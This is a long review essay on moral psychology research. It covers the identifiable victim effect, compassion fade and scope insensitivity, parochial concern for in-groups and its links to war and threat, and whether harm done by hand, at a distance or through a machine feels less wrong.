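The evidence for the identifiable victim effect weakened as samples grew. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of .05 between identification and helping, so identification accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The largest study, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of .004. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalyzed the same results and found signs of publication bias, meaning that positive findings are published more often than null ones. They estimated the correlation at .002.

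They also repeated the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this replication as failed. The type of victim explained an estimated 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

An independent team repeated Kogut and Ritov's hypothetical experiment online in 2019, using the original photographs. The final analysis included 1,835 Americans, enough to detect effects far weaker than the original one. Neither the number of children, nor whether they were identified, nor the combination of the two affected contributions, distress or sympathy. Participants did offer less for children described as Russian. The $5 limit on offers was a serious weakness. The average offer was about $3, and in one condition more than a third of participants offered the maximum, so the limit may have hidden some differences.

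*The elusive power of the individual victim* reports two experiments. In one, 924 Americans read an appeal about a single named mother living in poverty, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or millions together with one named mother. They then said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. In the other, 1,085 people read either a text close to the original story of Rokia or a version about girls across Kenya. The text came with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. The number of victims did not significantly affect pledges, feelings, support for aid policies or willingness to volunteer. The samples were large enough to reliably detect effects of about .11, but not one as small as Lee and Feeley's .05. An effect that small, if it exists, would hardly explain public indifference to mass suffering.

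Failed replications have also weakened the evidence for diminishing concern. According to FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Ziano and colleagues (2021) tried three times to repeat the first study in the 1997 paper by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, and each time found the opposite of numbing, which they call sensitization. FORRT records the project's overall outcome as mixed, so this reversal doesn't refute everything in the original paper. But it means the effect of the number at risk can change direction even when researchers follow the same design.

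The best remaining support for compassion fade is *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts et al., 2019), a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people. It found that people intended to help less, and did help less, when there were more victims. Its abstract mentions no correction for publication bias, though one seems much needed. The samples average about 140 people. An experiment with 70 people in each of two groups will usually miss a small effect, so the small studies that do report one probably exaggerate it. Lee and Feeley's average nearly vanished after such a correction. The compassion-fade average might not, because their meta-analysis examined whether victims were identified rather than how many there were. But the uncorrected average is weak evidence against several null results from much larger samples.

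These failed replications count against compassion fade but in favor of scope insensitivity. If eight sick children attract the same contribution as one, the exponent is zero. The team that repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment noted that most people would agree that a larger tragedy deserves more resources, yet their participants did not offer more.

### Proposed mechanisms

Slovic's explanation is that when we attend to a victim, we form a mental image, which produces a feeling that moves us to help. One child is easy to picture, but a larger group spreads our attention and gives a vaguer image. In an experiment by Dickert and Slovic, participants felt less sympathy for a child when other children were also in view.

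If the difficulty is that a group doesn't form a single image, presenting it as a unit should help. Västfjäll and colleagues tested this with 131 students. Hypothetical gifts fell from 31.8 kronor for one child to 20.0 for eight unrelated children, but eight children described as a family and shown in one photograph received 32.1. Making the group a unit therefore removed the decline, but the family of eight still received only about as much as the single child. Smith, Faro and Burson (2013), in *More for the many*, also found that people gave more to children when they formed a family, and more to endangered animals when they moved in unison.

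In *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, 21 young adults listened to short news stories while their brains were scanned. A region associated with perspective-taking responded more to stories about one person than to stories about many, whether the stories were terrible or neutral, such as one about a museum guide. These results fit the idea that people find it easier to take one person's perspective. The participants made no decisions about helping, so the scans can't show whether the difference in brain activity affects donations.

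A rival explanation is that people could feel more for a large group but stop themselves. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, first found that students expected helping eight children from Darfur to cost more than helping one. They then told half of another 120 students to expect a request for a donation. Students who expected no request felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Compassion for eight was lower among those who expected a request, as if they were protecting themselves from a feeling that could cost them money.

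In a further experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were. Only those who were good at controlling their emotions were less upset about larger groups. Their distress about the larger groups did not rise first and then fall, which suggests that they kept the feeling from developing. In another experiment, people felt less for larger groups when they were told to damp their emotions, but not when they were told to let themselves feel them.

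If this account is right, concern is limited by what people are willing to feel, and they can respond to larger numbers when the feeling has no downside for them. But the experiments were small, and several results were close to the threshold of significance. When students expected a request, the difference between one child and eight was not significant on its own. Västfjäll and colleagues also found that negative feelings did not predict giving, while a loss of positive feeling did, which is hard to explain if people give less because they are suppressing distress.

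People may also judge help by the proportion of victims it reaches. In Vienna, Dickert and colleagues showed 41 people graphs of possible rules for distributing food aid. Most preferred a rule that increased aid in proportion to need, and nobody chose one that reduced aid as need grew. The same people then chose between a project that would save 102 of 115 people and one that would save 105 of 247. About two-thirds of those who answered chose the project that would save three fewer lives. Saving 89% sounds good even without further information, but it is hard to tell whether 105 lives is a lot.

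Finally, helping a few people among many can seem to make little difference. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga found that telling donors about people they could not help reduced their motivation to help those they could, an effect they call pseudo-inefficacy. The evidence is mixed on whether this explains compassion fade. Cameron and Payne found no difference in how effective people thought their help would be for one child or for eight. Västfjäll and colleagues found a small difference, but it didn't account for the gap in donations. Across many studies, however, Butts and colleagues found that perceived impact and the expectation of feeling good both helped explain lower giving to larger groups, while empathic concern did not.

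These mechanisms better explain why concern fails to rise with the number of people than why it would fall. A vague image of eight thousand people could easily produce the same feeling as one of eight hundred, but it doesn't follow that either would produce less feeling than one child does.

### Seeing the numbers side by side

In most of these experiments, each participant saw only one appeal, which psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people see two or more options and can compare them. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues found that people who saw only one number would donate about the same to save 100 polar bears as to save 200. When people saw both numbers, they offered twice as much for 200. In terms of the formula, the exponent rose from 0 to 1, though only the presentation had changed.

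Hsee argues that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Nearly everyone agrees that more lives matter more, but people who see only the number 200 can't tell whether it is large. When each person saw only one of two dictionaries, they offered more for the one with the better cover, but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Valuing a dictionary doesn't require sympathy, so at least part of the insensitivity in charity experiments probably comes from how people judge quantities in general.

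In *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021) tested joint evaluation, where donors can compare groups of different sizes, using appeals for 1, 2, 5, 7 and 12 people. Across three online experiments with 1,348 participants, people gave more to the larger groups. The meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues excluded joint-evaluation studies, so its negative average is not evidence of how donors behave in that setting.

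But even when people see both options, they don't always choose the one that saves more lives. The Viennese participants saw both food projects together, and most still chose the higher percentage over the larger number of lives. Comparison makes a difference of a hundred bears obvious, but people can easily overlook a difference of three lives when the percentages differ by 46 points.

*Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) analyzed real donations to more than 60,000 campaigns on GoFundMe, where visitors see many appeals in a grid. Among campaigns in the same category with similar descriptions, those with more people in the main photograph raised at least as much money as those with fewer, and more in some analyses. The published version, *Compassion for All* (2024), found that the benefit tapered off as the group grew.

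In *The Compassion Fade Effect*, Meier (2025) summarizes results from nearly 30,000 campaigns, which raised about $3,500 on average. Each additional person in the photograph was associated with about $25 more in donations, and donations peaked at six people. Going from one person to six would therefore add about $125, or less than 4%. These results contradict a strong compassion fade, but donations also rose far less than in proportion to the number of people. The data are an imperfect test of either pattern, because the number of people in a photograph may differ from the number who need help, and many donors are friends who follow a direct link and never see the other appeals. Meier also advises charities to show a single beneficiary when donors will see only one request, but the large replications give little support to that advice.

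People often hear about disasters one at a time, which is closer to separate evaluation. Dickert and colleagues compare the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in aid, with that year's floods in Pakistan, which affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion. Aid per affected person was about nine times higher in Haiti. This gap is consistent with insensitivity to numbers, but the disasters also differed in other ways, and a dollar of aid may have bought more in Pakistan.

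### Which claim survives

Scope insensitivity holds up best as a claim about cases that people judge one at a time. The bird survey is weak evidence on its own, since it was hypothetical and funded by an oil company with a stake in the answer. The second experiment in *The elusive power of the individual victim* is stronger evidence. Participants could pledge up to $50 and pledged less than $8 on average, so they had room to offer more for girls across Kenya than for one girl, but they didn't. The results on polar bears and on appeals for groups of different sizes show that people do respond to numbers when they have something to compare them with.

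When concern grows less than proportionally with the number of people in need, each additional person may often add less concern than the one before, but the evidence for any particular curve is poor. Compassion fade has the least support as a general feature of human psychology. It may occur with small groups of unrelated children, or when people expect sympathy to cost them money, but the largest experiments did not find it. They also did not find that people help identified victims more than statistical ones.

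Concern often stays level as the number of people in need grows, rather than collapsing as the popular version suggests, so an evolutionary account has less to explain. It still has to explain why concern often stays level and why a simple comparison can make people respond to numbers again. Whether a level response is a mistake depends partly on what a donor's money can achieve.

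## How far does concern reach beyond one's own group, and what makes it shrink?

The Americans who offered less for sick children described as Russian showed parochial concern, which is greater moral concern for one's own group than for outsiders. Almost every large study finds some parochial concern, but researchers disagree about how strong it is, whether it evolved through war, and whether it grows when people feel threatened.

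### How strong the preference is

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports the widest survey of parochial concern, which covered about 64,000 people in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between two people with the same standard of living. They couldn't keep any of it, so selfishness couldn't affect their answers. In two questions, they divided the money between a random stranger from their own country and a member of one of their own groups (a relative, a friend, a neighbor, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background). In another, they divided it between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world. Moral universalism is the degree to which a person treats strangers as generously as members of their own groups, so a full universalist would give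 each recipient $500.

On average, people gave about 63% to the insider. Half of the decisions were equal splits, and 15% gave the insider everything. People favored relatives most, and they favored friends and neighbors more than people who shared only their religion or ethnicity. Familiarity therefore seems to matter more than a shared label. Labels matter too, since people clearly favored compatriots they didn't know over foreigners.

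Half of the respondents were asked what would be morally right, and this lowered the insider's share by only 0.6 percentage points. Many people evidently think they should favor their own group, so the preference doesn't violate their principles.

In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) asked 1,403 Americans to compare pairs of charities. When participants divided a donation between children in their own country and children abroad, they gave an average of 61% to 65% to the children at home, depending on the wording. Across all versions, the average answer differed from an equal split by 0.52 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of about this size (Cohen's d = 0.5) medium.

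The preference is usually weaker in experiments on cooperation. A meta-analysis found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders (d = 0.32). If levels of cooperation follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen act toward an insider would be more cooperative than one toward an outsider about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The effect was 0.19 in tasks such as the dictator game, where the recipient can do nothing in return, and 0.42 in tasks where each person's earnings depended on the other's choice. People may therefore favor insiders partly because they trust them more, and not only because they care more about them.

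In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 participants each make twelve decisions about how much of a small endowment to give to a partner, who received double the amount and could give in return. Four partners were compatriots, four were foreigners and four were of unknown nationality. People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, significantly so in 39, but the average effect was small (d = 0.22). They also expected compatriots to give more, and this expectation was associated with their favoritism. They favored compatriots just as much when their choices would stay private as when they would become public, which counts against the idea that people do so only to protect their reputation.

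These averages hide large differences between groups and tasks. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* reports that the odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times higher when the other person was an insider. At that ratio, someone who was generous to outsiders half the time would be generous to insiders 82% of the time. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, a field experiment in a mentoring program, found that participants did not, on average, prefer people from their own center. About 68% treated both sides alike, and the rest split evenly between favoring their own center and the other one.

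Nationality can also affect concern where race does not. In *Race, nationality, and partisanship shape U.S. public support for climate disaster aid*, Charnysh, Kalow and colleagues (2026) showed 7,511 Americans a drawing of a Black or a white family that had lost its home in a flood. Participants supported aid less when the family lived in Brazil or South Africa than when it lived in the United States, and the gap was widest among Republicans. The race of the foreign families made no significant difference.

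People who favor insiders can still be quite decent to strangers. In the 42-nation experiment, participants gave away about 41% of their endowment on average, even though two-thirds of their partners were foreigners or people of unknown nationality. Most of these choices were hypothetical, but paying people for their decisions made no significant difference in the three countries where Romano and colleagues tested it. In the Gallup survey, most respondents said they had helped a stranger in the past month, including those who gave strangers the least in the money task.

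### What a split of money can't show

*How to properly measure moral universalism* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2026) criticizes an earlier version of the task, which told respondents that both recipients had the same income. The same income buys different amounts in different countries, so a respondent might favor a compatriot only to even out what the two could buy. The recipients could also differ in savings and property. The newer wording, which says both have the same standard of living, largely avoids these problems.

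The criticism of the word "stranger" still applies. About 70% of Americans are Christian, so a Christian who divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American is probably dividing it between two Christians. This would make favoritism toward large groups look weaker than it is, and it may partly explain why people seem to favor family more than members of their own religion.

Some people in the study by Cappelen and colleagues gave strangers more than insiders, and among them, those who gave strangers the most were the least likely to report having helped one. The researchers concluded that many had misunderstood the question or that interviewers had recorded their answers backwards, and reversed the answers of the 6.8% of respondents who most consistently gave strangers more. Most of their results are similar without the reversal.

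A more basic limit is that the task measures only relative concern. Suppose a person gives weight w(in) to the insider's welfare and w(out) to the stranger's, and each extra dollar matters less the more someone receives. Under the logarithmic version of this assumption that Cappelen and colleagues use, the insider's share is

w(in) / (w(in) + w(out)).

Someone who gives the insider 63% is therefore counting the insider's welfare about 1.7 times as heavily as the stranger's. But very different changes in concern can produce the same split:

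| Change | Weight on insider | Weight on stranger | Insider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| More concern for insiders | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Less concern for strangers | 2 | 0.67 | 75% |
| Less concern for everyone, above all strangers | 1 | 0.33 | 75% |

Strangers may be no worse off if people start to care more about insiders, but they lose help if people start to care less about strangers. To tell these changes apart, researchers need a neutral recipient for comparison. Romano and colleagues used partners of unknown nationality and concluded that people wanted to favor compatriots rather than treat foreigners badly. A meta-analysis of cooperation reached the same conclusion about groups in general.

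Abbink and Harris (2019), in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, had people in Thailand divide a large sum among supporters of two rival political movements, politically neutral people and themselves. Supporters of each movement gave their own side more than they gave neutral people, and gave their rivals less. In artificial groups with no history of conflict, people favored their own group but didn't discriminate against the others.

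### Did care for insiders evolve through war?

People can favor insiders without being hostile to outsiders, but an influential hypothesis holds that the two dispositions evolved together. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) traces the idea to Darwin. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) turned it into a model showing how selection could favor both dispositions even though each puts the individual at a disadvantage.

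People in the model are either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists give up something to produce a benefit that their whole group shares. If an altruist gives up 1 unit to produce 2 units, split equally among a group of 26, she gets back about 0.08, for a net loss of about 0.92. Tolerant people gain from peaceful exchange with other groups, while parochial people forgo those gains. Within any group, then, tolerant non-altruists do best, and selection should eliminate both altruism and parochialism.

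War can reverse this result. When two groups meet, the chance of hostility is 1 minus the product of their tolerant shares, or 36% if each group is 80% tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, because the other parochials won't risk their lives for the group. Suppose parochial altruists make up 60% of one group and 40% of the other. A hostile encounter then has a 20% chance of leading to war, which is the difference between the two shares. The stronger group wins 60% of such wars, and the rest are draws. In every war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If a group loses, half of its remaining members also die, and the winners' children take their places. An individual parochial altruist would leave more descendants by being tolerant or selfish, but groups with many parochial altruists spread.

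Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups over many generations. Everyone started as a tolerant non-altruist, according to their *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. The population spent most of its time in one of two states and shifted between them rarely and abruptly. In one, most people were tolerant non-altruists and the groups lived in peace. In the other, most were parochial altruists, and 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate of real war deaths among early humans that is more than three times as high, so the result doesn't depend on an implausible amount of violence.

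The main dispute is about that estimate. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* points out that archaeologists have not found evidence of widespread violence between groups in the Pleistocene. Some of the warlike societies that writers cite as models of the distant past were not hunter-gatherers, and raiding may have become profitable only once herders and farmers had concentrated wealth worth taking. Foragers did sometimes fight in large numbers, and Choi and Bowles mention an Australian battle with about 700 combatants. But foragers also had the trade partnerships and visits that Boyd and Richerson describe, and Grueter argues that attraction to outsiders evolved too.

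Other pressures could have produced human cooperation. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions shared child-rearing and the need to find food together. If one of these was the main cause, care for insiders could have evolved without hostility to outsiders.

Several studies of living people have found no correlation between how much a person cooperates with insiders and how hostile they are to outsiders. This counts against the idea that cooperation and hostility form a single trait, but less clearly against Choi and Bowles's model, in which people can inherit altruism and parochialism separately. Like the simulations of one-shot generosity, the model shows only that a process could have worked.

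### Concern that depends on conditions

Buchanan and Powell, the philosophers who defend the conditional view, accept much of the warlike picture of the past but deny that people must therefore remain parochial. Even if groups were often hostile, they could also gain from trade and marriage with one another. Selection might then have favored people who were exclusive when outsiders seemed dangerous and more open when they did not. Buchanan and Powell compare this to the water flea's armor, which grows in response to cues that predators are near. They suggest that the cues for humans include infectious disease and competition with other groups over scarce resources. Inclusive morality can develop where people are safe and prosperous, but it becomes fragile when these cues return.

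The account makes several predictions:

- People in safe and prosperous societies should be less parochial than people who live with poverty, disease or violence.
- Concern for outsiders should fall when a threat appears and recover when it passes.
- The fall should mainly affect outsiders. If people give less to everyone, they may simply have less to spare.
- If the response develops in childhood, as armor does in a growing water flea, threats early in life should have the most lasting effects.

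Buchanan and Powell also use the account to explain long-run moral change, but history is a poor test of it because wealth, institutions and ideas changed together. Surveys and experiments can test some of the conditions separately.

### Prosperity and disease

The Gallup data contradict the simplest form of the first prediction. Strangers' average share ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, and people in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist (r = −0.24). Income had no relation to how people divided money between compatriots and foreigners (r = −0.01). Within countries, people with higher incomes also gave strangers slightly less. More educated people and city dwellers were more universalist in rich Western countries but less so in poorer ones. Women and younger people were more universalist almost everywhere, but only by about 2 percentage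 points.

The way a society organizes cooperation may matter more than its wealth. Among countries with similar incomes, those with tighter traditional kinship networks were less universalist (r = −0.42), as were those where more people marry their cousins (r = −0.44). People who had lived under democracy for more of their lives were more universalist than would be expected for their age and country. Migrants from more democratic countries were also more universalist than other migrants in the same place. This fits the importance that Buchanan and Powell give to institutions, but the result on lifetime experience of democracy is statistically significant only when Cappelen and colleagues reverse the suspect answers. A respondent's country also explained only 8.4% of the variation in universalism, so most of the variation is among people who live under the same institutions.

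In the 42-nation experiment, favoritism toward compatriots hardly varied between countries, and neither the rule of law nor government effectiveness predicted it. This may be because the task differed from the one in Cappelen and colleagues' survey, where respondents had nothing of their own at stake and often chose between a stranger and someone they knew.

Romano and colleagues found no relation between a nation's exposure to disease and its favoritism toward compatriots, although disease could plausibly make people avoid outsiders, who may carry infections that are new to the group. People in nations with more infectious disease in their past cooperated less with insiders and outsiders alike, so both of the weights above were lower and their ratio was about the same.

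A nation's history of disease is a crude measure of present threat, so people might still react to a new epidemic by avoiding foreigners. We can't tell from the Gallup interviews whether this happened during the Covid-19 pandemic, because they took place between September 2020 and February 2021 and there was no earlier round to compare them with.

### Scarcity and competition

Evolutionary reasoning supports more than one prediction about scarcity. Buchanan and Powell expect it to make people more exclusive, but the anthropologists Pisor and Surbeck have argued that unpredictable resources could favor friendly relations between groups, since neighbors can help each other through bad years. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* reports that Voors and colleagues found that people in Burundi who had lived through drought were more altruistic toward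 members of their own group. This finding doesn't by itself show that they cared less about outsiders.

Scarcity can also turn people against insiders. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) studied a contest between two people who each received ten units of money. The attacker could spend units to take what the defender kept, and the defender could spend units to prevent it. Whatever either spent was lost. The 12,863 participants in 51 countries spent more on attack and on defense against a compatriot than against a foreigner or a stranger, which the researchers had not predicted.

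In another study of 400 British people, participants trusted compatriots more and returned more money to them, but also attacked them harder. People who thought they competed with compatriots for scarce resources attacked them more. These are correlations, and offering a personal bonus to the highest earner in a group had no effect on attacks.

Competition between groups had a clearer effect. In an experiment with 552 people in artificial groups, some participants could earn a bonus if their group contributed more to its own pool than the other group did to its pool. They favored their own group more than participants without that bonus did. By contrast, *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* reports that people who had to compete with members of their own group stopped favoring it and favored the other group. Favoritism therefore seems to depend on whom people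 see as their rivals, including whether they think one side's gain must be the other's loss, rather than on scarcity itself.

### War and what it leaves behind

Researchers have studied conflict more directly, but they have not found one consistent pattern. After wars in the Republic of Georgia and Sierra Leone, Bauer and colleagues gave people there simple choices about how to share with others. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* summarizes the results. People who had experienced war were more egalitarian toward insiders, but they treated outsiders no differently. The effect lasted in people who were about 7 to 20 years old during the war, but it was small in those who were older and absent in those who were younger. In Burundi, victims of violence were similarly more altruistic toward their neighbors.

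In *Cooperation and conflict*, Silva and Mace (2014) measured donations to schools and the return of lost letters among Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. Conflict was associated with smaller donations to the other side's schools and fewer returns of its letters, but not with more help for one's own side. Socio-economic status had a larger effect on cooperation than conflict did.

Silva and Mace (*Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, 2015) tracked donations in Belfast before, during and after sectarian riots. Donations to a neutral charity and to both sides' schools fell. Because they measured giving over time, their study is better evidence of conflict's immediate effect than a comparison between places with more and less conflict. The results also go against the idea that conflict makes people rally around their own group.

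Heller and Halabi (2022), in *The Underlying Process of Prosocial Behavior Among Soldiers*, found that Israeli soldiers who had thought about their own death were more willing to help a Jewish father in need and less willing to help an Arab one. Only 76 soldiers took part, so this result is weak evidence.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what researchers measured. Deciding how to share money in a quiet room long after a war differs from being asked to donate during a riot, when people may be frightened or short of money. A history of violence also doesn't always affect behavior. When Romano, Gross and De Dreu ran their contest with 552 people in Kenya, it made no difference whether the participants came from the Luo and Kikuyu, who have a history of violent conflict, or from communities with more peaceful relations.

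The evidence on war supports Buchanan and Powell's general claim that parochial concern depends on experience, and the sensitive period in Georgia and Sierra Leone fits their developmental comparison. But the evidence doesn't show that threat reliably reduces concern for outsiders. It also suggests that the effects of war may not fade quickly, since people who had been children or teenagers during those wars still favored insiders more strongly after the fighting ended.

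## Does harm at a distance or through a machine feel less wrong?

For most of human history, a killer usually had to be within a spear's throw of the victim and rely on muscle. Killers can now press a button, sometimes from another continent. If the aversion to harming people evolved as a response to violence by hand, it may be weak when a machine does the work. Most of the evidence comes from stories about runaway trolleys, and it supports the narrower claim that how wrong a harm feels depends on its purpose as well as on the use of muscle.

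### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both acts save five people and kill one, but most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the man.

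The psychologist Joshua Greene has defended an evolutionary explanation, in which pushing someone triggers an automatic emotional alarm. Ancestral people could push, hit and strangle one another, so selection could have produced an aversion to those acts. They had no switches that killed people, so on this account flipping one doesn't trigger the alarm.

The two cases also differ in other ways. The man on the footbridge is close by, the killer touches him, and his body stops the trolley. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) separated these features in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. They focused mainly on personal force, meaning that the agent's muscles produce the force that acts on the victim. Pushing someone with a stick counts, but shooting someone doesn't, because an explosion drives the bullet.

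People in New York and Boston each read one version of the footbridge story and rated how acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale. Physical contact made no significant difference, since they rated pushing the man with a pole about the same as pushing him by hand. In other versions, a switch opened a trapdoor under the man, and whether the switch was beside him or far away made no significant difference. But using a machine did make the killing more acceptable to people. They rated using the nearby switch as more acceptable than pushing with the pole (d = 0.40, a little below a medium effect), though it still averaged only about 5 out of 9.

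In a smaller experiment, 91 online volunteers judged a scenario in which the driver of an overloaded speedboat can reach five drowning swimmers only by getting rid of a passenger who can't swim. They used a seven-point scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 meant permissible. Pushing the passenger out by hand averaged 2.28, pushing him with an oar averaged 2.33, and accelerating so that he fell off the back averaged 3.3.

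### Why force matters mainly when harm is a means

In all these stories, harming the victim is part of the plan. According to the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in ethics, causing harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. For example, under this doctrine it is wrong to bomb civilians to win a war, but it may be permissible to bomb a weapons factory even though civilians nearby will die.

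Greene and colleagues tested whether this distinction changes the effect of personal force. In one story, a bystander has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and he collides with a man and knocks him to his death. In another, he has to push the man out of the way. Two other stories involve a switch and no personal force. People rated the deliberate push as significantly less acceptable than any of the other acts. Although the collision also involved contact and the agent's own muscles, people rated it about as acceptable as hitting a switch.

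The same pattern appeared when Greene and colleagues reanalyzed ratings of 19 other dilemmas, using the seven-point scale:

| | Without personal force | With personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |

Personal force lowered the average by 0.66 points when the harm was a means. When the harm was a side effect, the average was slightly higher with personal force, but the difference was not significant.

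Greene and colleagues suggest that the aversion comes from a mental process that checks plans for action and rejects those that involve harming someone with one's own muscles. A plan to push someone includes both the movement and the harm it is meant to cause. If a runner heading for a switch foresees colliding with someone, the collision isn't part of the plan, because the runner doesn't need it to reach the switch. When a person uses a switch to harm someone, the harm may be part of the plan, but the person's muscles only move the switch.

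The ratings don't establish this proposal, and it depends on what counts as an intended harm. For the plan to work, the man who gets pushed aside has to move, but he doesn't have to die. One could say the same of the man on the original footbridge, since his body has to stop the trolley but he doesn't have to die. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and also leave open whether throwing something counts as personal force. That matters for the evolutionary hypothesis because people threw spears and stones long before they had machines.

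### Does the pattern hold across cultures?

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into three cultural clusters. The main analysis left out 81% of them, often because they already knew such dilemmas or had failed an attention check. The first three columns of figures below compare trolley stories with and without personal force, and the last comes from a separate set of trolley stories.

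| Cluster | People | Drop in rating with personal force (nine-point scale) | Effect size (d) | Did force matter more when harm was a means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 381 | 0.85 | 0.38 | Inconclusive |
| Southern | 622 | 1.10 | 0.51 | Inconclusive |
| Western | 566 | 0.59 | 0.29 | Yes |

People in every cluster found the sacrifice less acceptable when it involved personal force, and the speedboat stories gave the same result. The effect was, if anything, weakest in the West, where most earlier research took place.

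The combined effect of force and intention is less certain. Bago and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,800 people per cluster to test it, but after exclusions they had only 690 in the South and 323 in the East. For the trolley stories, the evidence became strong in the South when they included people who knew the dilemmas, and in the East as well when they included everyone. The evidence from the speedboat stories remained inconclusive in both clusters.

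These participants were mostly young, educated and online, and none came from a small hunter-gatherer society. The results therefore show that the effect of personal force is widespread in the modern world. Either an inherited aversion or a widely shared upbringing could explain this.

### Does distance matter after all?

A newer study, *The closer you are, the more it hurts* (Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano, 2026), did find an effect of distance. It used interactive videos of the footbridge case, shown from the chooser's point of view. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes the study's two experiments. In the first, 261 people could sacrifice someone by pushing, by shooting or by pulling a lever that opened a trapdoor. They were less willing to do so when they had to be closer to the victim. But only the push involved personal force, so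 this experiment can't separate the effect of force from that of distance.

In the second experiment, the choice always involved the lever, and only the victim's apparent distance changed. The 46 participants were more willing to sacrifice him when he looked farther away. Kara-Yakoubian concludes that closeness itself plays a central role. Alfeo and colleagues conclude more narrowly that large differences in perceived distance affect choices and small ones do not.

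This result may be compatible with the earlier null result. Greene's participants read a story with a diagram and judged someone else's act, while Alfeo's participants saw the victim and chose what to do themselves. Distance may matter more when it changes what people can see. But an experiment with 46 people is weak evidence and needs repeating with a much larger sample.

### From judgments to conduct

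In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues looked for a bodily aversion to violent acts. Volunteers performed pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun into an experimenter's face, while the researchers measured how much their blood vessels constricted, which is a sign of stress. The vessels constricted more during these attacks than when people watched the same acts or made harmless movements that took similar effort. The volunteers knew that nobody would get hurt, so concern about the outcome can't easily explain the reaction. But firing a gun does not involve personal force as Greene and colleagues define it, so the aversion may extend beyond personal force to other familiar kinds of violence.

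Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, described in 1965, are the best-known evidence that closeness affects conduct. An experimenter ordered participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. When the man was in another room and they could only hear him pound on the wall, 65% of participants continued to the highest level. The share was 62.5% when they could also hear his voice, 40% when he was in the same room, and 30% when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate. Obedience fell more when participants could see the man but still only had to press switches than when they also had to use force on him.

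Researchers have also tested whether answers to trolley stories predict what people do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told 192 students that a machine would give five mice a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. The students' earlier answers to ten hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. Another 83 students, who only imagined the situation, were twice as likely not to press it. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* notes that if emotion makes people refuse to sacrifice one for many, seeing live mice should have made refusal more common rather than less.

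Critics replied that a general preference in trolley stories is not a judgment about the mice, and that moral judgments are worth studying even if people don't act on them. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, answered that the real-life experiment had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one they had found in the imagined version. They are therefore unlikely to have missed a link that strong, but this doesn't answer the first objection.

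A later experiment, with people instead of mice as the possible victims, found that hypothetical answers matched behavior more closely. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an early version of the paper, reports that 438 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a painful shock and giving the shock to a third person instead. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the later version, reports that hypothetical answers moderately predicted these choices. Physical closeness to the possible victims had no significant effect. When participants faced the choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly, a motive that a single trolley story can't reveal.

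Closeness did matter in an experiment with insects. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how Rutchick and colleagues had people operate a machine that seemed to kill ladybugs. People in the same room as the machine killed fewer than those who operated it remotely. Whether remote participants thought the machine was in another room or another state made no significant difference.

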